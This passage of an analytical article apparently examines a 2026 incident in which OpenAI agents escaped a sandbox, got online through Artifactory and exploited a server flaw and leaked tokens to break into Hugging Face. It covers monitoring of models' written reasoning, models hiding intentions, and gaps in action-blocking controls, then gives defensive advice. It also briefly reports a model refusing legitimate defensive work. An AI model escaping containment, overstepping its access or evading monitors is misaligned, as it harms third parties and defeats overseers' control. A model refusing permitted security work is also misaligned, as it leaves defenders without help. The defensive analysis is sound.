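One objection is that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it is trying to do. Forlini points to research, including work at Anthropic, that found cases where it did not. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The system's checks on actions also give some protection, because an agent that writes nothing incriminating still has to send a request to the server it is trying to enter.

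The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argued for a stricter approach, in which software inspects each proposed action before it runs and can block it. If the software applies a fixed rule, a model cannot get past it by persuasion. The group wrote that the gap in this incident "wasn't detection" but the absence of anything that could stop the agents midway. That is a fair account of 27 June, when staff understood much of what was happening and let it continue, but it is wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's tools did not detect at all. A fixed rule also has to be the right one. The agents got online by using Artifactory to fetch things, which was its intended purpose. A rule permitting requests to Artifactory would have let them through, though they might have been stopped by a rule limiting the addresses Artifactory could fetch from.

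It is doubtful that any sandbox can hold a much stronger model. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox and believed it worked, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. The summary of an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), says that Altman explains why sandboxing superhuman models is an "unsolved safety dilemma".

There are also some grounds for doubting OpenAI's follow-through. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. But the same article quotes the safety lead Mia Glaese as saying that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back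 to normal", which suggests that the new restrictions were disrupting its research.

### What a company can do for itself

Containment at one developer does not protect a company from criminals or from another developer's agents. In August more than 100 organisations called for stronger cyber defences. Much of the work this requires is long-established practice that helps against most of the four exposures, even at businesses that use no AI.

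Replacing exposed credentials is the obvious first step. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found on 10 July let it write to users' accounts as well as read them. If their owners had cancelled them, the agents would have had to find another way in. A company can search its public code and files for keys, cancel any it finds and make new ones expire after a few weeks. The main drawback is the staff time this takes, because every program that relies on an old key stops working until somebody gives it the new one. A search can also miss keys. OpenAI wrote that the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, so the dataset may not have contained them in full.

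Companies should also limit what each agent or machine can do once it is inside. At Hugging Face, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the way the site handled a common scientific file format. A dataset could point to a file on the server and cause the server to expose its own secrets. Hugging Face could not have patched the flaw beforehand, but the consequences depended on what those secrets gave access to. A server that only processes datasets hardly needs keys to the company's staff messaging or private code, and if those keys aren't stored on it, an intruder can't steal them from it.

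Limits on permissions make an agent less convenient to use. If a person had to approve each of the invoicing agent's 50 daily payments and took a minute over each, the approvals would take about 208 hours a year. That is probably worthwhile for a company that could otherwise lose up to $150,000 in a day, though it uses up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The next step is to restrict outbound connections by limiting which addresses a machine or agent may contact. An intruder needs a route to send commands in and stolen data out. A company can block every address except those on a short list, but staff then have to maintain the list, and legitimate work fails whenever they forget an entry. The invoicing agent could no longer look up an unfamiliar supplier without permission.

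A loose list of trusted sites would have given Hugging Face little protection, because the agents' script fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the list would surely have included. Hugging Face would have needed a narrower rule that let each server read only the dataset it was processing.

Logs let the victim of an intrusion find out what happened and help a developer identify its own agent, as Hugging Face's records did in July, though they don't stop the intruder. Services Australia received its warning 83 days after the intrusion, so an organisation in its position would need to keep logs for at least three months, and preferably a year. If a company produces 10 gigabytes of logs a day and pays 2 cents a month to store each gigabyte, a full year of logs would come to 3,650 gigabytes and cost $73 a month. Searching them costs more, and the company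 has to protect them because logs can contain passwords. It should also give every agent its own credential, which OpenAI had not done.

A company under attack may want AI to help read all this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face first tried an American model, whose restrictions on hacking made it useless for the job. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a good reason to choose such a model before an emergency and test what it refuses to do.

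Smaller companies will struggle to do all of this without help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In late July Nvidia announced a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to develop security tools, NDTV reports. Neither would replace routine work such as keeping keys out of public files.

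### Whether OpenAI gains from its own alarm

OpenAI also offered to help, which made some people suspicious. It ended its announcement of the break-in by inviting defenders to "apply for trusted access", a programme that lets selected organisations use its models for security work. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* argued that the company benefited from presenting both its models as dangerously powerful and itself as a responsible steward. It quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as saying that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team".

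Some critics suggested that OpenAI had staged the incident. Forlini wrote in Fortune on 24 July that there was "currently no evidence" of this, and that news reports described OpenAI's safety staff as alarmed. Evidence against the theory has since grown. Hugging Face had detected the intruders and called the police before OpenAI said anything, and outside reviewers later read the agents' transcripts. A hoax would also have been a strange way to win customers, since it would have advertised a product that, in the words of the AI safety commentator Robert Miles, "sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" (quoted in Weiß 2026, *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*).

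Miles's reply is a good answer to the claim that the incident was staged, but a weaker one to the milder complaint that OpenAI made use of a real accident. A model that finds unknown flaws in another firm's servers may look like a good product to a company shopping for security tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to saying so that week when he told journalists that the incident showed how good the models were at cybersecurity and that defenders should have access to them.

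Altman may still be right about defenders, as Hugging Face's trouble with the American model suggests. Advice can be sound even when the adviser profits from it, but customers should check it more carefully. A company can start by replacing exposed credentials, restricting connections and keeping logs, which require nothing from OpenAI, whatever it thinks of OpenAI's motives.

OpenAI also lost money and goodwill because of the break-in. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost in the millions by early August. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That was before OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and the monitoring overhead, and before California sued.

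Some people are similarly suspicious of calls to slow development, because a slowdown could benefit companies that are already ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the employees' statement as a conspiracy theory. It gives most of the credit to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, but that falls well short of running the campaign.

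Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that focusing on safety would require sacrifices but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. That confidence is also worth money to OpenAI. A slowdown that bound only OpenAI would be strong evidence that it was willing to make sacrifices for safety, and the August pause was a modest example. An agreement that bound every lab equally would be weaker evidence, because it would also protect OpenAI from being overtaken.
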